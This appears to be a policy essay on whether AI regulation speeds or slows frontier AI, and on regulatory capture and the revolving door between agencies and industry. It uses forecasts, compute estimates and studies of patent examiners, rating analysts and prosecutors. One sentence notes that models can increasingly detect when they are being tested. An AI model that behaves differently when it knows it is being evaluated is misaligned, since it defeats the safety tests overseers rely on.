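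Two objections apply even if officials want a race. First, they may want one even without regulation. Another commenter on Tabarrok's post asked how a lack of regulation would stop governments working on AI, given that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already drawn their attention. Second, governments may not matter much to the outcome. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that industry makes the vast majority of AI breakthroughs, unlike in nuclear weapons. An official's enthusiasm speeds up frontier AI only if the state provides something the companies lack.

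### Power, land, chips and contracts

The state can approve a power station quickly, offer federal land, share data, buy AI services in bulk and move one customer ahead of others in the queue for equipment.

The most ambitious forecast of this kind is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the leading labs to "voluntarily" merge, Congress to spend trillions on chips and power, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built in record time. He thought the government wouldn't need to formally nationalise the labs, because they could end up with a relationship to the Pentagon like Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's.

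Aschenbrenner presents this mainly as a prediction, though he also calls it the only sane option. He thinks plans to license frontier AI make a "category error". In his account, the state speeds up AI by taking charge of it rather than by regulating it. According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis, he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, which gave him a financial interest in people believing AGI was near.

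In Aschenbrenner's own history of the atomic bomb, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for government money and at first got only $6,000. Leo Szilard, another physicist on the project, believed that official sluggishness delayed it by at least a year. The project Aschenbrenner foresees for AI would also bring extreme vetting, constant monitoring and work in secure rooms. He wants these measures to stop China stealing the technology, but they would probably slow researchers down and make them harder to recruit.

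Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, estimated how much a national project could speed up frontier AI. They assumed three years of spending at the Apollo programme's peak share of American GDP, 0.8%, or about $244 billion a year. That would pay for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, roughly 500 times larger than any run up to mid-2025. If the largest runs had instead kept growing fourfold each year, they would have taken about four and a half years to reach that size, until around the end of 2029. The project would therefore reach it about two years sooner.

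Supplying the electricity looked manageable. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use, but developers already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that the power supply would cost about $8 billion, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to have its orders filled first.

About half of the gain needs no new money. Pooling the country's AI chips in one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power, equal to about a year of normal growth. This partly answers a commenter on the forum LessWrong who, in reply to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argued that the state could add little to the roughly $200 billion already going into AI capabilities. The commenter also thought that government money could do far more for safety research, which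 was getting only about $0.1 billion.

Two years is best read as an upper estimate. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support, and they do not predict that a project will happen. They point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off the chip supply, and that developers need time to run smaller experiments before a very large training run. Their figures also measure computing power, not what the resulting model can do. Since the plan needs three years of spending, a project that began in 2027 would miss its date.

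*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a 2025 workshop in which six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated how likely it is that a government-led project will build the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The estimates were conditional on someone in the United States building that system by 2035. A project counted as government-led only if officials decided when to start and stop development and the government acquired the finished model.

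| Who builds the system | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Any government-led project | 34% (90% interval: 11–61%) |
| – a consortium of labs led by the government | 14% |
| – a single private contractor | 9% |
| – a government laboratory | 4% |
| – a company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| – a company legally compelled to build it | 3% |

The experts gave 40% on average and the forecasters 28%. Participants also put the chance of military or intelligence control at 46% if such a project succeeded. They had seen a list of 35 earlier American innovations. The government led 78% of the megaprojects on that list but only 23% of the past AI developments, so the estimate depends heavily on which group one uses for comparison. Three hours of discussion barely changed anyone's estimate.

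The workshop forecast who would build the system, not how soon. It did not count strong regulation or buying a finished model as government leadership, so most of the ways officials are likely to get involved fall within the other 66%.

Many of these are forms of what some writers call soft nationalisation, in which a government adds controls over AI companies one at a time, such as inspections, security rules, contracts and board seats, without taking ownership. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a 2025 forum post, suggests that a few officials could simply turn up at each lab and ask to follow its progress. The post argues that government control could worsen an international race but also reduce the number of separate AGI projects, and leaves open which effect would be larger. Soft nationalisation can promote AI as well as restrain it, because an official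 posted to a lab to watch for danger can also advise the Pentagon on what to buy.

### Weak rules in place of strict ones

A new federal law could speed up AI if it displaced stricter rules. It could do this by preempting state laws, or by capping liability, since developers that owe less for the harm they cause have less reason to wait and test.

In a hypothetical case, a state law would delay each new model by four months, and Congress replaces it with a federal review that takes one month. Developers release three months sooner than they would have under the state law, but a month later than they would with no law. The federal review counts as acceleration only when compared with the state law, and only if that law would have survived in court and actually delayed releases.

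Weak rules could also make strict ones less likely later. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations*, an essay by a supporter of a global ban on superintelligence, calls this "regulation fatigue" because legislators who have already passed one AI law may not see why they need another. The 2023 post on pause advocacy gives the example of lawmakers who worry only about users tricking a model into giving dangerous answers. Developers can then spend billions on fixing that problem and keep building larger models with official approval.

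But weak rules can also make legislators more comfortable with regulating AI. The essay on weak regulations finds the evidence on which effect is stronger inconclusive, and supports weak regulations anyway. It also rejects a more elaborate worry, that limits on chip exports will spur other countries to build their own chips, on the grounds that "making things harder does not make things easier". This seems a sensible default assumption, and anyone who says that a particular rule will backfire ought to explain why it is an exception.

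Fear of a foreign rival can weaken rules without any new law. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country becomes safer by dismantling oversight and winning the AI race, and argues that this belief produces shared danger instead of strength. In this account, the lack of regulation speeds up AI development, so Abiri's argument supports stricter rules.

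### Licences that concentrate money and talent

The last mechanism is a restriction on who can compete. In another of 1a3orn's stories, a law requires a licence to train any model using more than a set amount of computation. This outlaws every useful open-source model, so customers have to buy from the few licensed companies. Those companies double their profits and later take over most of the economy.

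Compliance costs that small firms cannot afford would also concentrate the industry. For concentration to speed up the frontier, the licensed companies have to spend their extra profits on more capable models rather than dividends. Researchers from the firms that shut down have to join them and be at least as productive there. The gains also have to outweigh whatever the industry loses when rivals disappear.

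Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling chips suggests a possible speedup of about a year if a single organisation ended up with all of them. A licensing law that left three or four developers would have a much smaller effect. 1a3orn describes the open-source models as small and far less general than those of the large companies, which suggests that banning them would slow the frontier only slightly. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), by contrast, credits open source with "huge technological progress through broad participation". If that is right, a licensing law would slow progress. The essay opposes such laws mainly because they concentrate power, which would be just as troubling if progress were slow.

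Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI partly over such concerns, fears a pause that in practice exempts the large companies. In the discussion of Tabarrok's essay, he said the rules then most likely to pass, which combined model testing with measures to reduce risk, could easily end up this way. Such a pause would remove the smaller developers competing with the large companies, though it would not speed up the large companies directly. Kokotajlo still supported regulation, and thought one advantage of a general pause was that it would be harder to capture than anything more nuanced.

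### Regulation and promotion are different things

Only some of these mechanisms need a safety rule at all.

| Mechanism | Could it happen with no new safety rules? |
|---|---|
| Approval reassures buyers | Hardly, because the safety review is what reassures them |
| Agency becomes a promoter | Yes, though a dual mandate would also weaken its safety work |
| Officials start or intensify a race | Yes |
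| State supplies power, land, chips, data and contracts | Yes |
| Weak rules displace strict ones | Partly, since Congress can override state laws or limit liability without setting any standard |
| Licences concentrate the industry | No, although large government contracts could have a similar effect |

The mechanisms with the largest plausible effects, the race and the supply of power and chips, are ways of promoting AI rather than regulating it. David Mathers raised this objection to Tabarrok's essay, arguing that government involvement does not rise or fall as a single quantity. A government could leave OpenAI alone and still spend heavily on military AI. Mathers added that if companies do the basic research for commercial reasons, slowing them down will also slow military AI.

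Tabarrok's position is closer to this than his title suggests. He thinks government control would probably slow AI progress overall but speed up "the most dystopian uses" relative to others. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on Tabarrok, complained that supporters of regulation had written very little about how capture might make an AI catastrophe more likely. He feared that strong regulation could lead to totalitarianism, or leave AI in the hands of governments that are worse than companies at making it safe, but he did not say that AI would arrive sooner.

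Much the same is true of 1a3orn's remaining stories. In one, a manager orders a safety researcher to stop looking for dangerous capabilities and work only on a trivial fault that the law requires the company to fix before release. In another, the United States shuts down its AI labs and the research moves abroad, so the world is back where it started after a delay of one to four years. 1a3orn objects that this delay does not improve safety.

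The objection about the dial is weaker when the same package both promotes and regulates AI. A legislature might offer AI companies faster permits in return for accepting safety reviews, or a campaign for safety rules might first get generals interested in AI. A commenter on *How Pause AI advocacy could be net harmful* worried that regulation to pause AI could change the landscape and cause "net acceleration", but expected the campaigning alone to do relatively little.

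### When faster permits outweigh a safety review

A law that combines faster permits with safety reviews could either speed up or delay frontier AI, as an example with invented numbers shows. A company plans to release two modest models and then a much more capable one, which needs a new data centre. Without government action, the capable model would come out in month 48. Congress then passes a law that speeds up permits, so the data centre opens nine months earlier, but also requires a safety review that delays each of the three releases.

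If the company can work on its next model while officials review the last one, the capable model is delayed only by its own three-month review and comes out in month 42, six months early. But if the company needs the revenue and user feedback from each release before it can start on the next model, the three reviews delay the capable model by nine months in total, so it comes out in month 48 and no time is gained.

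In general, the acceleration is A = P − nR, where P is the time the permits save, R is the length of one review, and n is the number of reviews that delay the capable model. The net effect is a speedup only if each review is shorter than P/n, which here is nine months if one review delays the model and three months if all three do.

| Length of each review | Only the last review counts | All three reviews count |
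|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 7 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| 3 months | 6 months earlier | no change |
| 6 months | 3 months earlier | 9 months later |
| 9 months | no change | 18 months later |
| 12 months | 3 months later | 27 months later |

The permits save nine months only if the building is delaying the company. If the chips can arrive only two months early, P falls to two, and a single three-month review makes the capable model a month late. With a three-month review, both modest models come out late in every case, even when the capable one comes out early.

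The effect of a review also depends on when it happens. A review before training delays the development of new capabilities, while a review before release delays customers' access to a model that the company can already use in its own research.

Finally, Congress might have passed the faster permits anyway. If there was a 50% chance of that, the package brings the permits forward by only 4.5 months on average, and a single three-month review reduces the expected gain to a month and a half. If the chance was above two-thirds, the package would be expected to cause a delay. So someone who claims that a safety law will speed up AI through permits has to show that the permits depended on the safety law.

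## The case that regulation restrains an industry and capture can be limited

The opposing position rests on the claims that rules usually slow an industry down, and that capture comes in degrees and lawmakers can reduce it. People can hold either claim without the other. For example, a libertarian who accepts the first may want no regulator at all.

### Opponents who agree that rules slow AI

Regulation can hold back products that lawmakers never had in mind. Responding to a 300-page draft AI bill in Congress, the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, compared predicting AI's course in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996. It cited AI products that companies could not launch in Europe at first because of concerns about the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. But these late launches are only weak evidence that rules delay frontier AI, since the developers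 had already built the products.

The Cato Institute also credits light regulation with America's lead in the internet age. That may be right, but the US government paid for the research network that the internet grew from, so the example mixes light regulation with active promotion. Cato does not oppose every rule. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room for light regulation that deals with the main concerns about AI.

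The economist Tyler Cowen wants AI to advance quickly and thinks a government takeover would prevent that. TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026) summarizes his March 2026 column of the same name. According to the summary, he argued that private companies built the strongest models even in China, that top researchers command tens of millions of dollars, that governments have a poor record with advanced software, and that bureaucratic purchasing would ruin the companies making the progress.

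This is nearly the reverse of Aschenbrenner's forecast that a government project would build AGI in record time. Cowen's points about pay and management count against a state laboratory, but much less against a project that hires the existing labs as contractors, which is closer to what Aschenbrenner expected. Cowen also distrusts the state for a reason unrelated to speed. In the closing passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The AI arms race* (2026), he says the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself".

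*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI development a great deal. The essay puts most weight on "building the brakes", meaning that governments should at least give themselves the option of slowing down if the evidence of danger gets stronger. Its case is strongest for idealised forms of restraint, which leaves open how much an actual law would achieve.

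Cato and the advocates of restraint agree that rules slow AI, though they want opposite things. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because anyone who thought rules had no effect would have little reason to campaign for or against them. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* is an exception, concluding that the effect of safety rules on the race is too small to matter, "so small that even the sign is uncertain".

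A government can stop an AI product. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the shutdown of June 2026, which kept two models offline for 18 days. But a developer can still work on its next model during a shutdown like this.

### What weak rules might achieve

The essay on weak regulations, whose author wants a global ban on superintelligence, argues that such rules would slow AI only slightly. Limits on chip exports would delay development in other countries, and mandatory safety tests would have a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault.

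According to the essay, regulation is more promising as a way to inform governments and the public, which it could do without delaying any models. Officials cannot enforce a ban unless they know who can build advanced AI, so they would first need to monitor developers or chips. If companies have to publish test results and cannot punish whistleblowers, alarming behaviour is more likely to become public and prompt governments to act.

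The author weighs this against the benefits people lose when technology arrives later and the time campaigners could have spent on stronger laws. A group that only signs a statement supporting a bill, as many did for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, gives up little of that time. AI companies also argue that legislation may displace more sensible rules of their own, but the author finds it hard to believe that they would do the right thing unprompted.

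Weak rules can also fail without any capture. Most frontier developers already publish a safety framework, a document describing how they will handle dangerous capabilities. If a law forced developers to follow their frameworks, they might write ones that commit them to nothing. Safety tests have a different weakness, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

### Why the degree of capture matters

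Carpenter and Moss argue that people who casually allege capture too often go on to demand that the government abolish the agency or its rules. They call this attitude fatalism. They accept that capture is a real threat, but point out that regulation has made food safer, bank deposits more secure, and air and water cleaner.

A legislature can have good reason to create an agency that might be captured, as long as it expects the agency to do more good than harm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI regulator would be worth 4 to the public if weakly captured and −3 if strongly captured, while having no regulator is worth 0. If the chance of strong capture is p, the regulator's expected value is 4(1 − p) − 3p, or 4 − 7p, which is positive as long as p is below 4/7, or about 57%. A safeguard that cut the chance of strong capture from 60% to 40% would raise the expected value from −0.2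 to 1.2, making the regulator worth creating.

If strong capture would be a disaster, with a loss of 30 instead of 3, the regulator is worth having only when the chance of strong capture is below about 12%. People who fear, as Ngo does, that AI regulation could lead to totalitarianism can therefore accept everything Carpenter and Moss say about ordinary agencies and still oppose a powerful AI regulator.

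Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, though their demanding standard of proof may partly explain why they find so few cases. Differences between agencies and over time are better evidence that capture can be limited. In the same volume, Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer studied how the US mine safety agency responded to accidents. They found that changes in political leadership and in public attention to mine safety affected enforcement, in addition to the industry's influence. If enforcement varies for such reasons, capture doesn't automatically follow from regulating an industry.

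An honest agency can look captured when its officials rely on the industry for information about a complex subject. Nolan McCarty argues in another chapter that the public may still be better off with this kind of regulation than if the government banned the activity or left it alone. His argument fits AI well, but a captured agency could also use it as an excuse.

Governments have also replaced failing agencies instead of deregulating. The US Interior Department replaced the Minerals Management Service, and France replaced its medicines regulator after a scandal over the drug Mediator. ProMarket, published by a University of Chicago centre named after Stigler, likewise says that capture alone rarely justifies dismantling a whole regime. It adds that capture is hard to measure, which makes it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Moss and Carpenter, for instance, list the public comment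 period among their defences against capture, but Wagner describes it as a way for companies to overwhelm officials with paper.

### An industry left without rules

Without an agency to influence, companies would direct their efforts at Congress and the White House. The historian William Novak, in a chapter that Moss and Carpenter summarise, describes special-interest influence as a permanent problem of American democracy. Independent commissions helped to reduce corruption in legislatures, and then came under industry influence themselves. If AI companies are strong enough to capture an agency, they can probably also block or weaken a law.

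On this argument, a lack of rules may itself result from corrosive capture. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, argue in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026) that Google, Amazon and Meta fought regulation so that they could make their own rules. Many of the same companies could now dominate AI. They control the models, the cloud computing and much of the software that connects the two to customers, so other firms need their permission to innovate. Wheeler and Baer want an expert federal agency to set enforceable standards of conduct. Brookings published this criticism even though all three companies are donors.

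Wheeler (2026) has since criticised voluntary promises as an alternative to regulation, objecting in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the president's accord lets AI companies define the scope of their own oversight. Lina Khan, former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

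Federal policy has moved in the direction one would expect from this argument. A Hoover Institution paper describes how the administration rescinded safety requirements and sought to preempt state laws. In June 2026 the administration set up a voluntary scheme for labs to share models with federal evaluators, under an order that may not be read as authorising compulsory licences. The president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to get in the way of American leadership in AI.

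By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a critic would still have to show that the industry caused this lack of rules. The president may sincerely believe, as scholars at Cato do, that rules would make the country lose its lead. Corrosive capture is therefore a plausible explanation, but the policy record alone does not establish it.

Not all supporters of oversight trust the government to do it well. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* says that a system that depends on who is chief executive "is not a safety regime", but that a federal review under the direct influence of technology giants would be no better. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* gives a precedent. Broadcasting licences were supposed to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but the industry had those expectations weakened or removed until the licences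 mostly protected their holders.

### The comparison with flying

A commenter on 1a3orn's stories about AI regulation going wrong replied that aircraft manufacturing already has some of the same faults to some degree, but guessed that flying is still safer with substantial regulation than it would be without it. If so, showing that a regulator will have faults, including capture, does not show that it will make AI more dangerous.

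1a3orn answered that people disagree far more about what makes AI safe than about what makes flight safe. Some expect language models to level off and remain harmless, while others expect them to kill everyone. Rules written during that dispute might reflect the views of whoever happened to win a political struggle, or fix in law an opinion that everybody rejects two years later.

The disagreement about AI is a good reason not to write detailed technical standards yet. It is a weaker reason to oppose rules that make developers disclose what they find, because officials can require test results without deciding in advance who is right. Some of the agreement about flight came from investigating crashes, and AI developers may not be able to learn from a catastrophe in that way.

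Aviation also shows that a remedy for capture can remove some regulation and keep the rest. Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board but left a separate agency in charge of safety.

### Regulating only the largest developers

A size threshold is the most direct reply to the charge that compliance costs crush small firms. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier AI law to companies based on their spending, rather than to particular models or uses. Its sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The paper estimates that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. Dean Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing the proposal.

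With a threshold like this, the small developer in the earlier example, with $40 million in revenue, would pay nothing. The $20 million cost of licences and audits would be at most 2% of a covered company's research budget. Incumbents would bear a cost that entrants escape, which reverses the usual argument about fixed costs. However, a growing company might hold its spending just under $1 billion to avoid the law.

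Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to base the threshold for regulation on spending rather than the more common measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A fixed computation threshold covers smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so legislators later added a minimum training cost of $100 million to the bill. The threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below it but outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

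Rules on the use of AI can spread the burden much further. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments from companies using AI in decisions that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or healthcare. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an employer could conceivably have needed one just for using a language model to help draft a job description.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections to their plan to regulate only companies that spend above a set limit. The first is that a developer could split itself into several companies that each spend less than the limit, but banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and with so few frontier developers the split would be obvious. The second is that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheaper models, a law that covers only the largest companies will miss them. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that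 they have no very good answer to this, though they think the frontier would still need its own rules.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also reply, in effect, to 1a3orn. They think the main task of frontier regulation for now is to reduce uncertainty and disagreement about the risks, for example by requiring developers to report new capabilities regularly. But a threshold that spares small firms could make capture easier in another way. An agency that deals with only five to ten companies, all with a large stake in its decisions, would be in much the same position as the ICC with the railroads.

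### Where the two sides disagree

The dispute comes down to four questions that evidence can help to answer:

- Do officials favour the industry they oversee, perhaps because they hope to work in it? Those who fear capture expect softer treatment of likely employers. Their opponents think that officials may gain more from a reputation for expertise or toughness.
- Does money change decisions? Lobbying and donations may alter what an agency does, or they may mostly go to politicians who already agreed with the donor.
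- Do regulated industries speed up or slow down? Cato and the advocates of restraint expect them to slow down, while others expect official approval and state support to outweigh the delays.
- Can the design of an agency reduce capture? If it cannot, the choice is between a captured regulator and none, and the case for an AI agency depends on how much harm the capture would do.

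## Whether officials favour the firms that may hire them

For many officials, the industry they oversee is also the most likely source of a better-paid job. A US patent examiner with two years' experience earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start on as much as $160,000, according to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018). The movement of people between regulators and the firms they regulate is known as the revolving door. Its critics suspect that the prospect of a job in industry makes officials lenient, while its defenders think the prospect may make them stricter.

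### What each theory predicts

Under the quid pro quo hypothesis, an official goes easy on a firm and the firm later offers the official a job. Such bargains are sometimes explicit. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official, was sentenced to nine months in jail for inflating the price of a fleet of aircraft leased from Boeing, her future employer. But an explicit bargain is rarely necessary, because an official who hopes to ask a firm for a job already has a reason not to annoy it.

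In 1995 the economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant each described how the prospect of a job in industry could instead make officials tougher. Firms that need help with complicated rules want to hire people who know them well, so an ambitious official has reason to build expertise and demonstrate it by bringing hard cases. But Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) point out in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* that such officials might also favour needlessly complex rules, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable.

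People also move from industry into government. They may know where firms hide their problems, or they may trust their old colleagues too much.

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Favours in return for a job | Officials are softer on likely employers than on other firms, especially when those employers are hiring |
| Toughness as an advertisement | Officials who later leave are stricter than those who stay, and more of them leave when enforcement is intense |
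| Recruits bring knowledge | Staff from industry catch more faults |
| Recruits bring loyalty | Staff from industry catch fewer faults at firms connected with their old employer |

An official could easily be strict with every firm except one prospective employer. Researchers who compared that official with colleagues would see someone tough, and would miss the favouritism that appears when comparing how the official treated different firms. Much of the apparent conflict between studies comes from which of these comparisons they make.

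### How many officials move

Kanter and Carpenter (2023), in *The Revolving Door In Health Care Regulation*, traced people appointed to the US Department of Health and Human Services between 2004 and 2020. Just before their appointment, 15% worked in private industry, and 32% left for industry afterwards. The sample covered 766 political appointees, according to AIS Health's *One in Three HHS Appointees Exit for Industry Jobs* (2023). At both the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the agency that runs Medicare, more than half went straight to private industry.

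Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad followed 55 people who reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left, 15 later worked or consulted for drug companies, according to KFF Health News' *When Drug Reviewers Leave The FDA, They Often Work For Pharma*.

Moves like these are common across the economy. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, examined 12,869 firms and found that more than half had someone in a top position who had once worked for a federal agency. But many of these people never regulated their new employer. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes a study of 6,430 directors and executives at the largest listed American companies. Of these, 495 had come from government, most often the military, and only 128 of those had stayed in the sector they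 had worked on as officials. Few or none came from the Federal Aviation Administration or the Environmental Protection Agency.

Counts of job moves cannot show whether anyone did a favour. The 15 drug reviewers may have been lenient, or companies may have wanted them because they were unusually good at spotting weak evidence. Prasad thought the prospect of an industry job might make a reviewer more agreeable, but he found no impropriety in his count, as The Scientist's *Q&A* noted. The same limit applies to the list kept by the Revolving Door Project (2026), a campaign group that has counted more than 100 former senior Biden officials at AI companies. To find favouritism, researchers have to look at the decisions people made before they moved.

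### Patent examiners and the firms that hired them

The US Patent and Trademark Office records which examiner decided each application and which firm filed it, so Tabakovic and Wollmann could link about a million decisions from 2001 to 2016 to lists showing where former examiners later worked. Nearly all the examiners who moved went to law firms that file patent applications for inventors.

Comparing approval rates alone would mislead, since some examiners are generous to everybody and some law firms file better applications. Suppose examiners approve 60% of all applications, but one examiner approves 70% and one law firm wins approval 65% of the time. If these two advantages simply add up, this examiner should approve 75% of this firm's applications. If the real figure is 84% and the examiner later joins the firm, neither the examiner's generosity nor the quality of the firm's applications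 explains the extra nine points.

In the actual data, examiners were 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points (12.6% to 17.6%) more likely to grant a patent to a firm that later hired them, depending on the statistical controls. They could not have produced this gap by choosing easy applications from firms they liked, because the office distributes applications more or less at random within each specialised unit.

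One problem remains, which Tabakovic and Wollmann set out in an equation:

y = θx + η + ε

Here y is the patent protection an examiner gives a firm, and x is how much the examiner wants to work there. The other two terms, η and ε, together make up the protection the examiner honestly thinks the firm deserves. Capture means that θ is greater than zero. The difficulty is that η may be correlated with x. An examiner who admires a firm's work may both approve its applications and want to join it, without doing it any favours.

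Three further tests make this innocent explanation less likely:

- Examiners were also lenient towards firms close to the one that hired them. With the fullest controls, firms in the same postal district had approval rates 5 points higher, even though these firms never hired that examiner. People tend to choose jobs by location, so these were plausible employers too. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers call this somewhat stronger evidence than the main result.
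- The favouritism grew when jobs were available. It averaged 7.4 points in years of weak private-sector job growth and 16 points in years of strong growth. An examiner's honest admiration for a law firm should not follow the business cycle.
- Examiners who later left granted more patents to firms near their old universities, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed in government showed no such pattern, so fondness for a home region does not explain it.

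The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often, which suggests that examiners applied a lower standard. Examiners also narrowed the claims less. They normally added about 65 words of qualification to a patent's shortest main claim, but added 11.5 to 13.9 fewer when the applicant was a future employer.

This is the best evidence of individual favouritism in any of these studies, but it doesn't show that closing the revolving door would improve the patent office. Patents granted by the examiners who later left received 6% to 9% more citations than those granted by their colleagues. The prospect of a better job may have attracted good examiners or made them work harder. The favouritism probably did little damage in total, since these examiners handled only 7% of the applications, and their future employers had filed only some of those.

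### Credit-rating analysts

Credit-rating analysts work for private companies, but they face a similar temptation when they rate the debt of firms that might hire them. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same firms. Both ratings should rise if a firm's finances improve, so a rise in only the departing analyst's rating is more likely to reflect favouritism.

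Tabakovic and Wollmann found that analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they moved, but found no sign of inflation for the other firms the analysts rated. The effect was modest, at roughly 10% of a standard deviation in the ratings. If the standard deviation were three steps on the rating scale, that would be about a third of a step.

Elisabeth Kempf studied 245 analysts at Moody's, one of the big rating agencies. According to Emery and Faccio's summary, she found that investment banks generally preferred to hire the more accurate analysts, but that an analyst who was lenient towards a particular bank was also more likely to get a job there. ProMarket adds that analysts' ratings of their future employers' securities became less accurate only in their last year at Moody's. A study that averaged over an analyst's whole career could miss this decline.

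### Officials who get tougher

Most of the evidence for toughness comes from finance. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. Of these lawyers, 31% later left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

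As a group, the lawyers who left for law firms differed little from their colleagues, although they won larger damages in cases that had any. The evidence of tougher enforcement was clearer among those who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC, even though they should have been the most tempted to be lenient. When a lawyer's future firm was at the 75th percentile for how often it defended such cases, rather than in the middle of the range, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive were 7.4% more likely.

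On a few measures, however, enforcement was weaker among lawyers who worked in Washington and later joined these specialist firms, and among those whose new firm employed many former SEC staff.

The most important gap in this study is that it starts once the SEC has filed a case. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could do much more for that employer by never bringing charges, and the SEC does not publish the names of people it investigated but did not charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former staff "long before an investigation got to the litigation stage".

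Lucca and colleagues studied the careers of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators, using CVs those people had posted online. If banks rewarded leniency, fewer regulators should have left for private jobs when enforcement was harsh. More left, both in periods of harsh enforcement and in the states with the most severe actions. The researchers call the test "admittedly naïve", and it is, because a crackdown makes every bank want staff who understand it, so departures would rise even if the people leaving had been lenient. The data cannot show how any one regulator treated any one bank.

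*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) found that when financial firms hired former regulators between 2001 and 2015, their share prices rose by an average of 0.6% relative to their industry on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently valued these hires, possibly because they expected protection from the regulator. But the firms also became safer. Their firm-specific share-price volatility fell by about 7.5% in the next quarter, and they borrowed less. Firms that hired from an agency that did not regulate them showed no such change.

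This fits the idea that firms hire ex-regulators for their expertise, although a firm that had already decided to take fewer risks might hire one as part of that plan. Shive and Forster found little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after a hire. They could see only published penalties, so they conclude no more than that any favours were "not flagrant".

### Newer evidence from inside government

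Two recent studies find leniency among government lawyers. *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026) examined 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled criminal cases against companies between 2001 and mid-2025, 460 of whom later went into private practice. Companies whose prosecutor later left for private practice had a 37% chance of a lenient outcome, such as a dismissal or an agreement not to prosecute, compared with 30% for other companies. Their fines were also about $28,500 smaller, and the difference was clearest when a large law firm defended the company.

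This study and the SEC study both concern government lawyers who move to law firms, but their results may differ because Miller and Curry could observe decisions not to prosecute. Smallberg expected to find influence in such decisions, and deHaan and colleagues could not observe them. Department of Justice guidance gives prosecutors ten extra factors to weigh when the defendant is a company, which makes a lenient choice easy to justify. Prosecutors can also decide which facts to stress to their supervisors.

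Miller and Curry do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Cases do not go to prosecutors at random, and prosecutors who prefer negotiation may be more likely both to settle and to leave. Controlling for experience, law school and district did not change the result, but these variables measure a lawyer's temperament poorly.

*Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) studies officials before anyone hires them. US law bars senior officials from contacting their former agency on an employer's behalf for a year after they leave. The ban applies only above a certain basic salary, which was $172,400 in 2021, so officials who might want to do such work within that year have a reason to earn slightly less than the threshold.

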